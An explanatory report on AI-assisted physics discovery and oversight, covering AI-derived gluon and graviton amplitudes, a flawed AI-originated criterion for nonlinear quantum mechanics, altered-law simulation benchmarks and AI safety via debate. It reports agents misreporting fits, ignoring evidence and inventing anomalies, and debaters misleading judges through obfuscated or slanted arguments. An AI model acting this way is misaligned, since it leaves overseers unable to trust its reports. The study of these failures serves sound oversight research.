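This is the last factor of the formula, because the arrows add up to zero. A reader who can't follow the proof can still verify this in a few lines. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, the group spent a week taking the solution apart, checking it by hand and writing the paper.

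The first six-gluon results, the proof and the main hand check all used the same recursion, so a mistake in how the team set it up for Klein space could have affected all three. The most likely place for a mistake was the rule for handling divisions by zero. Physicists have considered several versions of this rule in Klein space, and the team used the standard one. *Amplitudes in self-dual (higher-spin) theories* (2026), by other physicists, has since calculated several of these amplitudes in a different formulation and got the same results. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) now gives the textbook argument and its half-collinear exception.

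### How much of it was the AI's work?

Alex Lupsasca, a co-author of the gluon paper who works for OpenAI, told the Harvard Gazette that the result was the first significant discovery in theoretical physics "done by an AI". *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, calls the result genuinely new but credits people with the key insight that the half-collinear case was worth investigating. It traces this insight to earlier work by Edward Witten and others, which the gluon paper cites.

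The accounts of what happened mostly agree. Three of the physicists already suspected that the amplitudes were not always zero, and Alfredo Guevara had worked out the long expressions. They had given the problem to an earlier version of ChatGPT the previous spring, and it had failed. Krys concludes that people found the gap in the textbook argument, that people and GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions together, and that the internal model probably produced the proof with little help. OpenAI hasn't released the transcripts for the gluon work, so outsiders can't check the conclusions about the simplification and the proof.

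On this evidence, people made the revision claim and AI systems worked out its consequences. The AI systems did less than the headlines suggested, but the formula and proof were still hard to find. Krys estimates having had less than a 5 percent chance of producing the proof without strong help, but could follow most of it with serious effort. Derivation is useful for oversight because following a proof is easier than finding one. Krys also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find the flaw in the textbook argument, and it succeeded only after a hint.

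### The extension to gravitons

The same five authors soon applied the idea to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026). They gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked for the equivalent in gravity. The model solved the problem using a theorem about networks that they had not expected to need, and it wrote a first draft of the paper. OpenAI published the transcript.

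For gravitons, the sizes of the [ij] matter as well as their signs. The size of [ij] is the area of the parallelogram that arrows i and j span. In a suitable decay region the amplitude is a product of n − 2 factors, each of the form

Sₐ = ½ × (sum of the areas that arrow a spans with all the other arrows)

The four arrows used above lie in this region. The arrows (1, 0) and (1, 1) supply the factors 6 and 4, so the amplitude is 24. The general formula for four gravitons is longer:

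½ (|[12]| |[34]| + |[13]| |[24]| + |[14]| |[23]|)

It gives ½ (24 + 15 + 9), which is also 24. For five gravitons the general expression has 44 terms, while the product has three factors.

The authors derived the product in two ways, one using the recursion and the other using a symmetry of gravity and the assumption that the amplitude varies smoothly within the region. The model had produced its answer long before the authors were ready to vouch for it. OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that much of the time between the two papers went into confirming derivations and writing them up.

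### A criterion that tested the wrong property

A few months earlier, a derivation whose central idea came from an AI system had fared much worse. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published a paper in *Physics Letters B* on whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear. In standard quantum mechanics, the equation that governs how a system changes does not depend on the system's current state. In 1989, Steven Weinberg proposed a version in which it does. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that this would allow faster-than-light signals.

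Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, looks for a general test of such theories. Relativity lets observers divide spacetime into successive moments in different ways, and predictions must not depend on the division. Suppose that somebody moves the present forward slightly at a point x and then at a distant point y. Doing so in the opposite order should lead to the same quantum state:

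UₓUᵧΨ = UᵧUₓΨ

Hsu works out what this requires of a nonlinear theory and applies it to three models. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu credits GPT-5 with the main idea, but the published paper's acknowledgements mention AI models only as aids, primarily for checking results, formatting and exploring related work. A reader commenting on Peter Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* objects to this difference.

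Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the condition tests whether the equation at each point depends only on that point, and doesn't test for nonlinearity. The table adds two linear theories to Hsu's three models.

| Theory | Nonlinear? | Depends on one point only? | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum field theory | No | Yes | Yes |
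| Linear theory that connects distant points | No | No | No |
| Weinberg's model | Yes | Yes | Yes, if operations at distant points can be swapped |
| Weinberg's model, spread over space | Yes | No | No |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's model (2022) | Yes | No | No |

The last column follows the third and ignores the second. Weinberg's model, the best-known example of a nonlinear theory that allows faster-than-light signals, passes.

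Oppenheim explains the signals with two particles whose spins are always opposite. Alice has one and Bob, far away, has the other. Suppose the equation for Bob's particle contains the term λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is the particle's spin and ⟨Z⟩ is its average value. At first ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so the term is zero too. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, Bob's must point down, so ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and the term is no longer zero. Alice's measurement has therefore changed the law that Bob's particle obeys. Hsu's condition doesn't cover measurements on such linked particles, so checking it can't reveal the problem.

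Hsu knew that Weinberg's model met the condition but argued that it would eventually fail, because nonlinear evolution would stop operations at distant points from being interchangeable. Diósi's *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026) finds mistakes in that argument and shows that the model continues to meet the condition. Oppenheim concludes that the model violates relativity and that the condition does not detect this. Diósi concludes instead that the model's equations are consistent with relativity, although the model allows faster-than-light signals, and that Hsu confused two separate properties.

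The older result assumes that Alice's measurement instantly changes the state of Bob's particle. Fedida and Kent (2026), in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?*, construct a nonlinear theory in which the change takes effect only where light from the measurement could have arrived. Their theory does not allow faster-than-light signals.

Hsu has answered critics in comments on their blogs, but does not appear to have published a formal reply. In one comment, Hsu says that the condition rules out Kaplan and Rajendran's model, so it may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, agrees that ruling out this model could be useful, since it was designed to avoid faster-than-light signals. But Kajuri points to a 1999 proof by Torre and Varadarajan that the formalism behind Hsu's paper breaks down in spacetimes with more than two dimensions, such as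 ours. Hsu replies that their proof concerns large changes to the present moment, while the condition concerns tiny ones.

### Why the checks missed it

Hsu had one AI model generate each step and others verify it, and the journal's referees then approved the paper. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also failed to spot the error when Oppenheim asked them to review the paper, although they accepted the criticism once he explained it. Oppenheim missed the error at first too. In the original version of his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he objected only that physicists had known the answer for 35 years, and he added the more serious problem in an update on 7 December.

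The reviewers could check each line of algebra without asking whether the final condition measured the right thing. Anyone who proposes a test for dangerous nonlinear theories should try it on a harmless nonlinear theory, a dangerous one, and linear theories of both kinds. This simple control would have helped here. An overseer can ask an AI system for a table of the results without being able to derive the condition, but would still need to know from an independent source that Weinberg's model allows faster-than-light signals.

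The gluon formula was easier to check than Hsu's condition because physicists already had several exact requirements that any correct answer must meet. For Hsu's condition, they had examples with known answers, and the condition gave the wrong answer for the most important one.

### Finding the missing axiom

A derivation can also fail because the accepted theory is incomplete. Two earlier systems, AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert, look for formulas that fit the data and also follow from a list of accepted axioms. If an axiom is missing, they can't certify even a correct formula. *AI Noether* (Srivastava, Dash and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that takes some axioms and a law that does not follow from them, then searches for the smallest addition that would make the law follow.

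The axioms and the law must be polynomial equations, so the system can treat them as geometric shapes. It works in three steps:

- It finds all the solutions that satisfy both the axioms and the law.
- It splits this set into pieces that can't be split further, much as the solutions of xy = 0 split into x = 0 and y = 0.
- It takes the equations that define each piece, adds them to the axioms one at a time, and tests whether the law now follows.

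One of the system's test cases is Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from the Sun. A simplified version with a circular orbit can be worked by hand. Let M be the Sun's mass, m the planet's mass, r the distance, p the period and ω the angular speed. Suppose that the known axioms are

F_g r² = GMm (the force of gravity)

F_c = mω²r (the force needed to hold the planet in its circle)

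ωp = 2π (the definition of the period)

and that the proposed law is

GMp² = 4π²r³

The law does not follow, because nothing relates the two forces. But the three axioms together imply

p²r² (F_g − F_c) = m (GMp² − 4π²r³)

If the law holds, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero. The period can't be zero, so either F_g = F_c or r = 0. Adding either equation to the axioms makes the law follow, provided the planet has some mass. The first is the missing axiom, that gravity supplies the force that holds the planet in its orbit. The second puts the planet at the centre of the Sun, so a physicist can discard it immediately.

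Nobody could have found F_g = F_c by fitting a curve to the observations, because astronomers measure periods and distances, not forces. Srivastava and colleagues see finding such axioms as the main use of the method. The system can also report that no single additional axiom would be enough.

The choice between candidates is often harder than in Kepler's case. In an example with only two axioms, Srivastava and colleagues list six minimal pairs that explain the same law. This is Duhem's problem in reverse, since several sets of assumptions lead to one correct prediction. An overseer with such a list should look for a prediction on which the candidates differ and have somebody test it.

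The system also can't check whether the law it receives is true. Suppose a systematic error made the constant in Kepler's law 4 percent too large, so that the proposed law was GMp² = 1.04 × 4π²r³. The same algebra would then yield F_g = 1.04 F_c as the missing axiom. The derivation would be valid, but its new claim about gravity would be the result of a measurement error.

### Physics in Lean

Some physicists now write their definitions and proofs in Lean, the proof assistant described earlier. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes a shared library called Physlib and reports that this work has already exposed errors in published physics.

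One error was in a widely cited 2006 paper on the two-Higgs-doublet model, a proposed extension of the Standard Model with a second set of Higgs fields. Such a theory makes sense only if its energy has a lowest possible value, and the paper gave a condition meant to guarantee this. The condition turned out not to be sufficient in a marginal case.

The expression y⁴ − xy shows how easily a condition of this kind can miss a case. It has a lowest value along every straight line through the origin, so someone who checked each direction might call it stable. But it has no lowest value overall: it equals −3 at x = 4, y = 1 and −30,000 at x = 4,000, y = 10, and it continues to fall without limit. Lean would not accept the step from "every direction" to "everywhere" without a proof, which cannot exist because the step is false.

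Lean might also have exposed the gap in the textbook argument about gluons, because a formal proof would have had to include the assumption that ⟨1a⟩ is not zero. It would have helped less with Hsu's paper if somebody had formalised only the derivation of the condition. It would have been more useful to formalise the claim that a theory meeting the condition can't send signals faster than light. Weinberg's model is a counterexample to that claim, so no proof of it could have succeeded.

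An overseer therefore has to choose the statement, or at least read it closely. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI systems are better at writing proofs than at choosing definitions, so the overseer's time is best spent on the definitions. These are usually much shorter than the proof, which Lean can check even if the AI system that wrote it knows far more mathematics than the overseer.

Even a well-chosen statement may not be true of the world. Krippendorf and colleagues give a short example where Lean confirms that a particle's kinetic energy, defined as ½mv², is never negative if its mass is positive. The proof is correct at any speed, but according to special relativity, a particle moving at half the speed of light has about 24 percent more kinetic energy than ½mv². Lean would have accepted theorems about either the classical or the relativistic formula, and physicists learned which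 one to use from experiments with fast particles.

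## Simulated worlds with altered laws: do AI systems follow the evidence?

An AI system that proposes a new law has to learn it from measurements, because a proof assistant cannot show which of two formulas is true of the world. It is hard to tell whether the system has done so. If it studies a planet's orbit and reports that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it may have worked this out from the data or recognised the problem and repeated the textbook answer.

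Researchers can separate these explanations by changing the law. They put an AI agent, a language model that can run experiments and write code by itself, into a simulation where gravity weakens with, say, the 1.5 power of distance instead of its square. The agent's measurements then point to a different law from the one it has read about. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they know the correct law, which they wouldn't know for certain when judging a real proposal to revise one.

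### Changing an exponent

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains nine altered versions of each of 12 well-known laws of physics, made for instance by changing an exponent or turning an addition into a multiplication. An AI agent chooses the inputs of each experiment, reads the simulator's output and then submits a formula. In the harder tasks, the altered law is one part of a larger system, and the agent knows the other equations but sees only the system's final output.

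An answer is correct if it has the same mathematical form as the hidden law, whatever the values of its constants. GPT-5 did best of the 11 models in this 2025 test, finding 72.9 percent of the laws overall but only 29.9 percent when the most heavily altered laws were part of the most complex systems.

In these tests the simulator returned exact values. When Zheng and colleagues added a tiny random error to the observations given to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, its accuracy fell by 13 to 15 percent. As the error grew, the model found fewer of the laws, but its predictions stayed about as good as before because it was submitting wrong formulas that fitted well.

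The ability to run code helped weak models but slightly hurt strong ones. GPT-5's score, for example, fell from 72.9 to 69.6 percent. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models use code to refine a formula that already fits fairly well and stop looking for others, but their evidence is only a correlation.

### Is the familiar law in the way?

An agent may miss an altered law because it relied on the familiar one or because the altered law was harder to find. In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by pairing every altered law with its original and using the same inputs and instructions for both. They used 20 classical laws and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The table shows how often nine models found the exact formula from four measurements that the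 researchers chose.

| Source of the law | Original found | Altered version found |
|---|---|---|
| Classical physics | 18–67% | 0% |
| Papers from 2026 | 13–21% | 6–11% |

Memory evidently accounts for much of the models' success with the classical laws, because the same models did far worse on new, unaltered relations. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that prior knowledge gets in the way of learning an altered law. The zero in the table is weak evidence for that, because four measurements may be enough to recognise a known law but too few to work out an unfamiliar one.

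Better evidence comes from a version of the task in which the agent received both formulas and had to decide from four measurements which one was in force. With the classical laws, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 82 to 98 percent of runs when the original law held, and in 88 to 97 percent when the altered one did. Weaker models leaned towards the familiar law. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate fell from 90 percent under the original law to 40 percent under the altered one, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash's fell from 92 to 48 percent, though the altered formulas are also more complicated, which may explain part of the drop. The strongest models could follow the evidence when they were given the alternative, so an overseer who suspects that an accepted law has an exception should give the AI system a rival formula to test.

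Finding the alternative unaided is much harder. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, took 118 problems from the research literature and altered a published formula in each, typically by adding a term. On problems where all 14 models could recite the published formula from memory, they recovered that part of the altered law in 92 percent of runs on average, but the complete law in only about 12 percent. In a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how light fades as it passes through a coloured liquid, all 14 models found the familiar formula but none found the whole altered law. Such an error is easy to overlook because most of the answer is right and only the alteration is missing. Newer models are improving, and GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42 percent of the tasks.

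An agent can also accept a new law and then calculate with the old one. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described invented worlds in everyday language and had three leading models work out the rules, make predictions and review their own work. In the hardest world, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size with ordinary physics, and none of the 15 runs passed. When an earlier step contained an error, the model's own review missed it at least two thirds of the time.

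### Good predictions from a wrong law

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, some with invisible particles, extra dimensions or forces that periodically reverse. The agent places test particles, watches them move, and after several rounds submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. To pass, it needs both accurate predictions and an explanation that a separate language model rates at least 0.9 out of 1.

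Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 11 models, passed half the worlds when it had five attempts at each and needed only one success. On a single attempt it passed 26.4 percent. The lower figure is more relevant to an overseer, who has no answer key for picking out the successful attempt. GPT-5.5 made better predictions, with about a fifth of the squared error, but passed only 36.4 percent of the worlds in five attempts. Its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments, while its predictions kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues think it tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers.

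*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) examined this gap more closely in a project called Synthetic Universes. The agent receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and reports a law. A program then runs the law on a later stretch of the same motion and on a motion with a different start, and passes it if both errors stay below 10 percent. A separate check tests whether the agent recovered the mechanism by comparing its formula with the hidden one.

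| Altered law | Good predictions | Law recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Drag grows with speed to the power 1.6, not 1 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.3, not 2 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| A spring pulls with stretch to the power 1.3, not 1 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A pendulum's restoring force is stronger at wide angles | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two other types, whose design was faulty or unconfirmed | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
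| Total | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Only two of the 20 runs found the right law and predicted well. Six predicted well with a wrong law, and three found the right law but predicted badly.

In one of the drag runs, the agent let the exponent vary and found a best fit of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. But it reported the familiar linear law because that law was simpler. The linear law passed, with errors of 2.3 percent on the later motion and 8.4 percent on the new start.

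A preference for simple exponents can be reasonable. Drag on a real object is roughly proportional to speed at low speeds and to the square of speed at high speeds, so a best-fit exponent of 1.54 could come from a mixture of the two. The agent's mistake was leaving the fit out of its answer. An overseer can avoid this by asking for both the law the agent recommends and the best fit with the exponent left free.

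Gravity produced the opposite result because the altered law leaves an obvious trace in the data. If gravity weakens with the power p of the distance, a planet on a nearly circular orbit travels through an angle of

360° / √(3 − p)

between one closest approach to its star and the next. For p = 2 this is 360 degrees, so the closest approach always happens at the same place. For p = 2.3 it is about 430 degrees, so the closest approach moves on by 70 degrees each time. In one run, the agent used this movement to reject 2 and arrive at about 2.30.

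Yet a small error in the exponent can ruin a long prediction. With p = 2.29 the angle is 427 degrees, which puts the closest approach 3 degrees off after one orbit and 30 degrees off after ten. Chauhan thinks it plausible that small errors built up this way, but has not confirmed it. An overseer who relied only on long-range predictions would have rejected three correct revisions of the law of gravity.

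The study was unfinished. Chauhan had attempted 23 of 60 planned runs, all with one agent based on Claude Code, and had results for only 2 of the 30 control runs with ordinary laws. The results therefore can't show that the agent does worse on altered laws than on ordinary ones, or that its reading caused the failures. Chauhan had also not finished checking whether the data in each run were good enough to tell the two laws apart, and acknowledges all these gaps. The completed runs do show that an agent can predict well without recovering the mechanism, and can recover the mechanism without predicting well, because a few clear examples are enough to establish that both can happen.

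### Testing where the laws disagree

A held-out test can reject a wrong law only if that law makes a noticeably wrong prediction under the conditions of the test. Suppose that the linear drag law and the altered one agree at a speed of 1 metre per second. At any other speed v, the altered drag is larger than the linear drag by a factor of

v^1.6 / v = v^0.6

The factor is only 1.12 at 1.2 metres per second, which is easy to miss, but it is 4 at 10 metres per second. One unseen measurement at 10 metres per second would therefore be more useful than a thousand near 1 metre per second.

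The pendulum run that predicted well had the same weakness. The agent reported a restoring force proportional to the angle, and its prediction errors were below 1 percent. The altered force exceeds the ordinary one by 3.5 percent at 5 degrees and by 42 percent at 60 degrees. The test motions evidently didn't reveal the difference, but the formula failed a separate check that covered a wider range of angles.

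An overseer should calculate what the old and new laws predict across the equipment's full range, find where the predictions differ most, and have somebody measure there. The overseer doesn't need to know how the AI system found the new law, but should choose the test conditions, because an AI system that chooses them could limit the tests to conditions where the two laws agree.

Sometimes the claim is too vague to use in a calculation. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, suggests testing such a claim under conditions one step away from those the agent used. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a way to tell muons from electrons by the light these particles produce in a simulated detector in ice. Three of the five agents free to choose their method measured the share of each particle's light that arrives in the first fifth or quarter of the flash. At 10 metres the average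 share was 92 percent for electrons and 69 percent for muons, which the agents attributed to electrons producing a sharper burst. At 25 metres the average share was 51 percent for both.

The explanation was wrong even at 10 metres. Within the first nanosecond, 37 percent of the muons' light had arrived but only 17 percent of the electrons'. Electrons produce much more light, and a few late arrivals lengthen the flash, so most of the light falls in the first quarter of its duration. Changing the distance reveals claims that the agent has generalized too far. But to catch a false explanation of a result that holds within its stated limits, Eulig had to know which quantity to calculate, and an overseer often won't know that.

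### Noticing an anomaly without being told

In most of these studies, the agent knows there is a law to find, and the instructions in DiscoverPhysics even warn that the laws may differ from ours. A scientist who encounters a real anomaly gets no such warning. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, notes that finding the error in a paper known to contain one is much easier than judging whether a paper contains any error.

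In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore told their agents only to explore. Their system, LongChang, simulates a room where an agent can push, throw and lift balls and boxes, and build its own instruments. Fourteen versions of the room each have one altered law. In one, for example, heavier objects fall more slowly. A report counts as a discovery only if it states the law correctly and the agent's recorded experiments support it.

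GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7 percent of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law just as often, but none of its reports met the requirement for evidence. GPT-6 Astra's experiments supported nearly all its reports, but most of the reports were incomplete. In one, it correctly reported that two red balls attract each other, but not how the attraction depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. The ranking of the models calls for some caution because the grader, like GPT-6 Astra, was an OpenAI model, and GPT-6 Astra approved the instruments that all the agents designed.

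Part of the difficulty was deciding what to investigate. In one room, a hidden force drives the red ball north but pauses whenever the agent pushes or throws something. Both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again by itself. Gemini continued its planned tests, while GPT-6 Astra dropped its plan, measured the delay and worked out the rule. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose to 28.6 percent.

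GPT-6 Astra also designed a good test to distinguish between two possible laws. A red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided and changed back at the next collision. The balls might be swapping colours, or each might be flipping between red and blue. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide. If balls swap colours, both should stay red, and if they flip, both should turn blue. Both stayed red, as expected if balls swap colours.

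### Ignoring contrary evidence

Agents often fail to use evidence they already have. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study of 619 chemistry tasks, some with real laboratory equipment. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68 percent of the tasks and made claims with no support in 53 percent. When results contradicted them, they successfully changed their answer only 26 percent of the time. According to Science News, the researchers had not yet tested reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps, so the figures probably understate what the best current systems can do.

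Eulig's experiment supports a more favourable view, with a qualification. The instructions for five agents contained a false statement about the particles, and all five rejected it after looking at their data. One of them then chose a poor measure and defended it with claims that its own tables contradicted. It had checked the statement in its instructions more carefully than its own claims. An overseer who plants a false statement to test whether an AI system is open to evidence could easily be reassured too soon.

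The evidence itself may also be false. *InquiTree* (2026) occasionally gave agents plausible but fake results during a longer investigation. An agent could repeat a study if its result seemed suspicious. Many models did little better than guessing when they judged results in isolation, and they could do even worse in the middle of an investigation. Their errors were mostly fake results they accepted, since they almost never questioned a genuine one.

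### Inventing an exception

An agent can also report a new law where the old one holds. LongChang measures this with a room where physics is ordinary. The grader rejected 13 of the 36 reports from that room (36.1 percent) because they claimed a false anomaly or explained ordinary behaviour without enough evidence. For example, DeepSeek's model noticed that a ball travelled further on a grey tile after equal pushes and concluded that the tile had less friction. The tile was only decoration, and the ball had already been moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference.

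All three reports from GLM-5.3 and all three from Kimi K3 were rejected, while none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 were. But three reports per model are too few to rule out a serious problem, because a model that invents an exception in 30 percent of its reports would still produce three clean ones in a row about a third of the time.

When exceptions are rare, false alarms easily outnumber real finds, as they do with errors in reference tables. If an AI system examined 1,000 accepted laws, 10 of which had an exception, it would find about two of those exceptions at GPT-6 Astra's discovery rate. If it also invented an exception for 5 percent of the other laws, it would report about 50 false ones.

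An overseer can't fix both failures by making the system more sceptical, because a system that always sides with the textbook avoids false discoveries only by making no discoveries at all. The overseer should test the system on a mixture of ordinary and altered worlds without revealing which is which, and count both false discoveries and missed ones. The ordinary worlds also need to vary, because a system that correctly finds nothing in one set of no-effect tests may still accept other false discoveries (*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, 2026).

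### What the simulators leave out

A simulator can run an experiment immediately and as often as the agent likes, and its data are usually cleaner than a laboratory's. SciGame's simulators add no measurement error. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) used NewtonBench in November 2026, also without noise.

Other simulators do add random error. DiscoverPhysics normally adds 5 percent, measured against the spread of the particles' motion. Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the physics well at 50 percent noise in a world with 26 particles, because it noticed the noise and designed experiments to reduce its effect, but the explanations became much worse above 20 percent in a world with only two particles. Huang and colleagues based their noise on real data by measuring how far the original observations scatter around the fitted law.

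But Huang and colleagues first removed local trends from that scatter, which also removed much of any systematic error in the real instruments. Wiemann and colleagues state that their worlds contain no such instrumental errors. An agent in one of these worlds can rely on its instruments completely, so if enough measurements disagree with the accepted law, the law is different in that world.

In a real laboratory, the instrument is usually the first thing to suspect. OPERA's neutrinos appeared to arrive earlier than light would have, at six-sigma significance, because of a loose fibre-optic cable. An agent that had learned in simulators to trust consistent data over textbooks would have accepted the result. High scores on altered laws show that an AI system can give up a familiar law, but not that it can tell when it should.

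The altered worlds also lack the connections between real laws. Physicists doubted OPERA's result within a week because neutrinos travelling faster than light should have lost most of their energy. If a programmer changes only one equation, the agent can't rely on this kind of argument, because the remaining laws may not fit the new one.

Researchers could make the worlds more realistic by adding faulty instruments. Some worlds would have an altered law and sound clocks. Others would have the ordinary law and a clock that starts to run late halfway through the experiment, as OPERA's did. The agent could use a second clock for a penalty, and "the instrument is wrong" would be among the possible correct answers. Because the researchers would know the truth about each world, they could count how often an agent mistakes a faulty clock for a changed law, or the reverse.

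## Debate and AI reviewers: can people judge claims they cannot check themselves?

Unlike the researchers who build simulated worlds, an overseer with a real revision claim has no answer key, and may also be unable to follow the argument. One proposal is to have a second AI system attack the claim while the overseer listens to both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the rules:

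- Two AI systems see a question, and each states an answer.
- They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
- A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.
- One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but no opponent points out what it left out. They often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 percent.

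### Why one disputed step can be enough

Debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose an AI system called Alice says there are 82,026 primes below 1,048,576. The true number is 82,025, but the judge can't count that far. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 82,026, so at least one is false. The opponent, Bob, points to a false count, and Alice has to split that half again. After 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

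The judge has tested a count of more than 80,000 primes by examining one number. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any question in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if doing so takes an astronomical amount of time. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real debaters are not perfect and people are not algorithms.

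In a small test, an AI judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time. In another version, an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, and the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time.

### How a debate can fail

A false argument may be too complex for anyone to find the mistake. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, though neither can feasibly locate the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that if one step in 1,000 is false and the opposing debater doesn't know which, that debater can only guess. The judge then sees an argument in which nobody has identified a mistake.

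Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a partial solution for arguments whose conclusions would still hold despite small errors. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) have since simplified and strengthened it in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their example is a claim that depends on whether most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check ten of the 66 at random and will find at least one that doesn't support the claim about 95 percent of the time. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about one would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive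 to single errors, and Alice loses.

Many revision claims fail if any one step is wrong. OPERA's faster-than-light neutrino result depended on every delay in a timing chain, and one loose fibre was enough to create the effect. In a debate, objecting to that sensitivity would have led to the right verdict on OPERA. But the same rule could reject a correct proof, which also depends on each of its steps. A proof assistant is a better check for proofs. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

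Time limits help a dishonest debater too. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that sound plausible and take many rounds to refute. The judge may run out of patience and go with a first impression.

A debater can also mislead the judge without making a false statement or causing a wrong verdict. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, an AI system correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but chooses its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance is to blame. The judge leaves with an untested opinion about maintenance, which was not the question being debated. In a debate about the value of a constant, an AI system could win with the correct value and still leave the judge unfairly distrustful of one laboratory. The paper proposes letting the opponent challenge a persistent slant across several rounds. This limits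 the kind of bias the paper models but gives the judge more work.

Judges may also be biased. People tend to accept an argument more easily if they already believe its conclusion. This matters a great deal for revision claims because an overseer normally starts out believing the handbook.

### An experiment with 507 judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can overcome a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). For each one, they wrote a true and a false general view, and ten pairs of specific statements that fit those views. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy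 in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

The judges were recruited online and grouped so that about half of each group began with the false general view. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancies, one copy defended either the true or the false statement.

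| What the judges saw or did | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with the final question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 57.1% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

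The gains from debate alone and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant. Discussion after the debate added almost nothing. Consultancy made the judges more confident but not more accurate.

The result is encouraging but less certain than it looks from the headline figures. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With 92 people, the debate score of 57.6 percent is only about 1.5 sigma above guessing and about 1.2 sigma above the final consultancy score. The debate group also started unusually low, so part of its rise may be regression to the mean. The consultants had to defend a false statement half the time, whereas an AI system that reports a revision usually has some reason to think it correct. Consultancy may therefore do better in practice than it did here.

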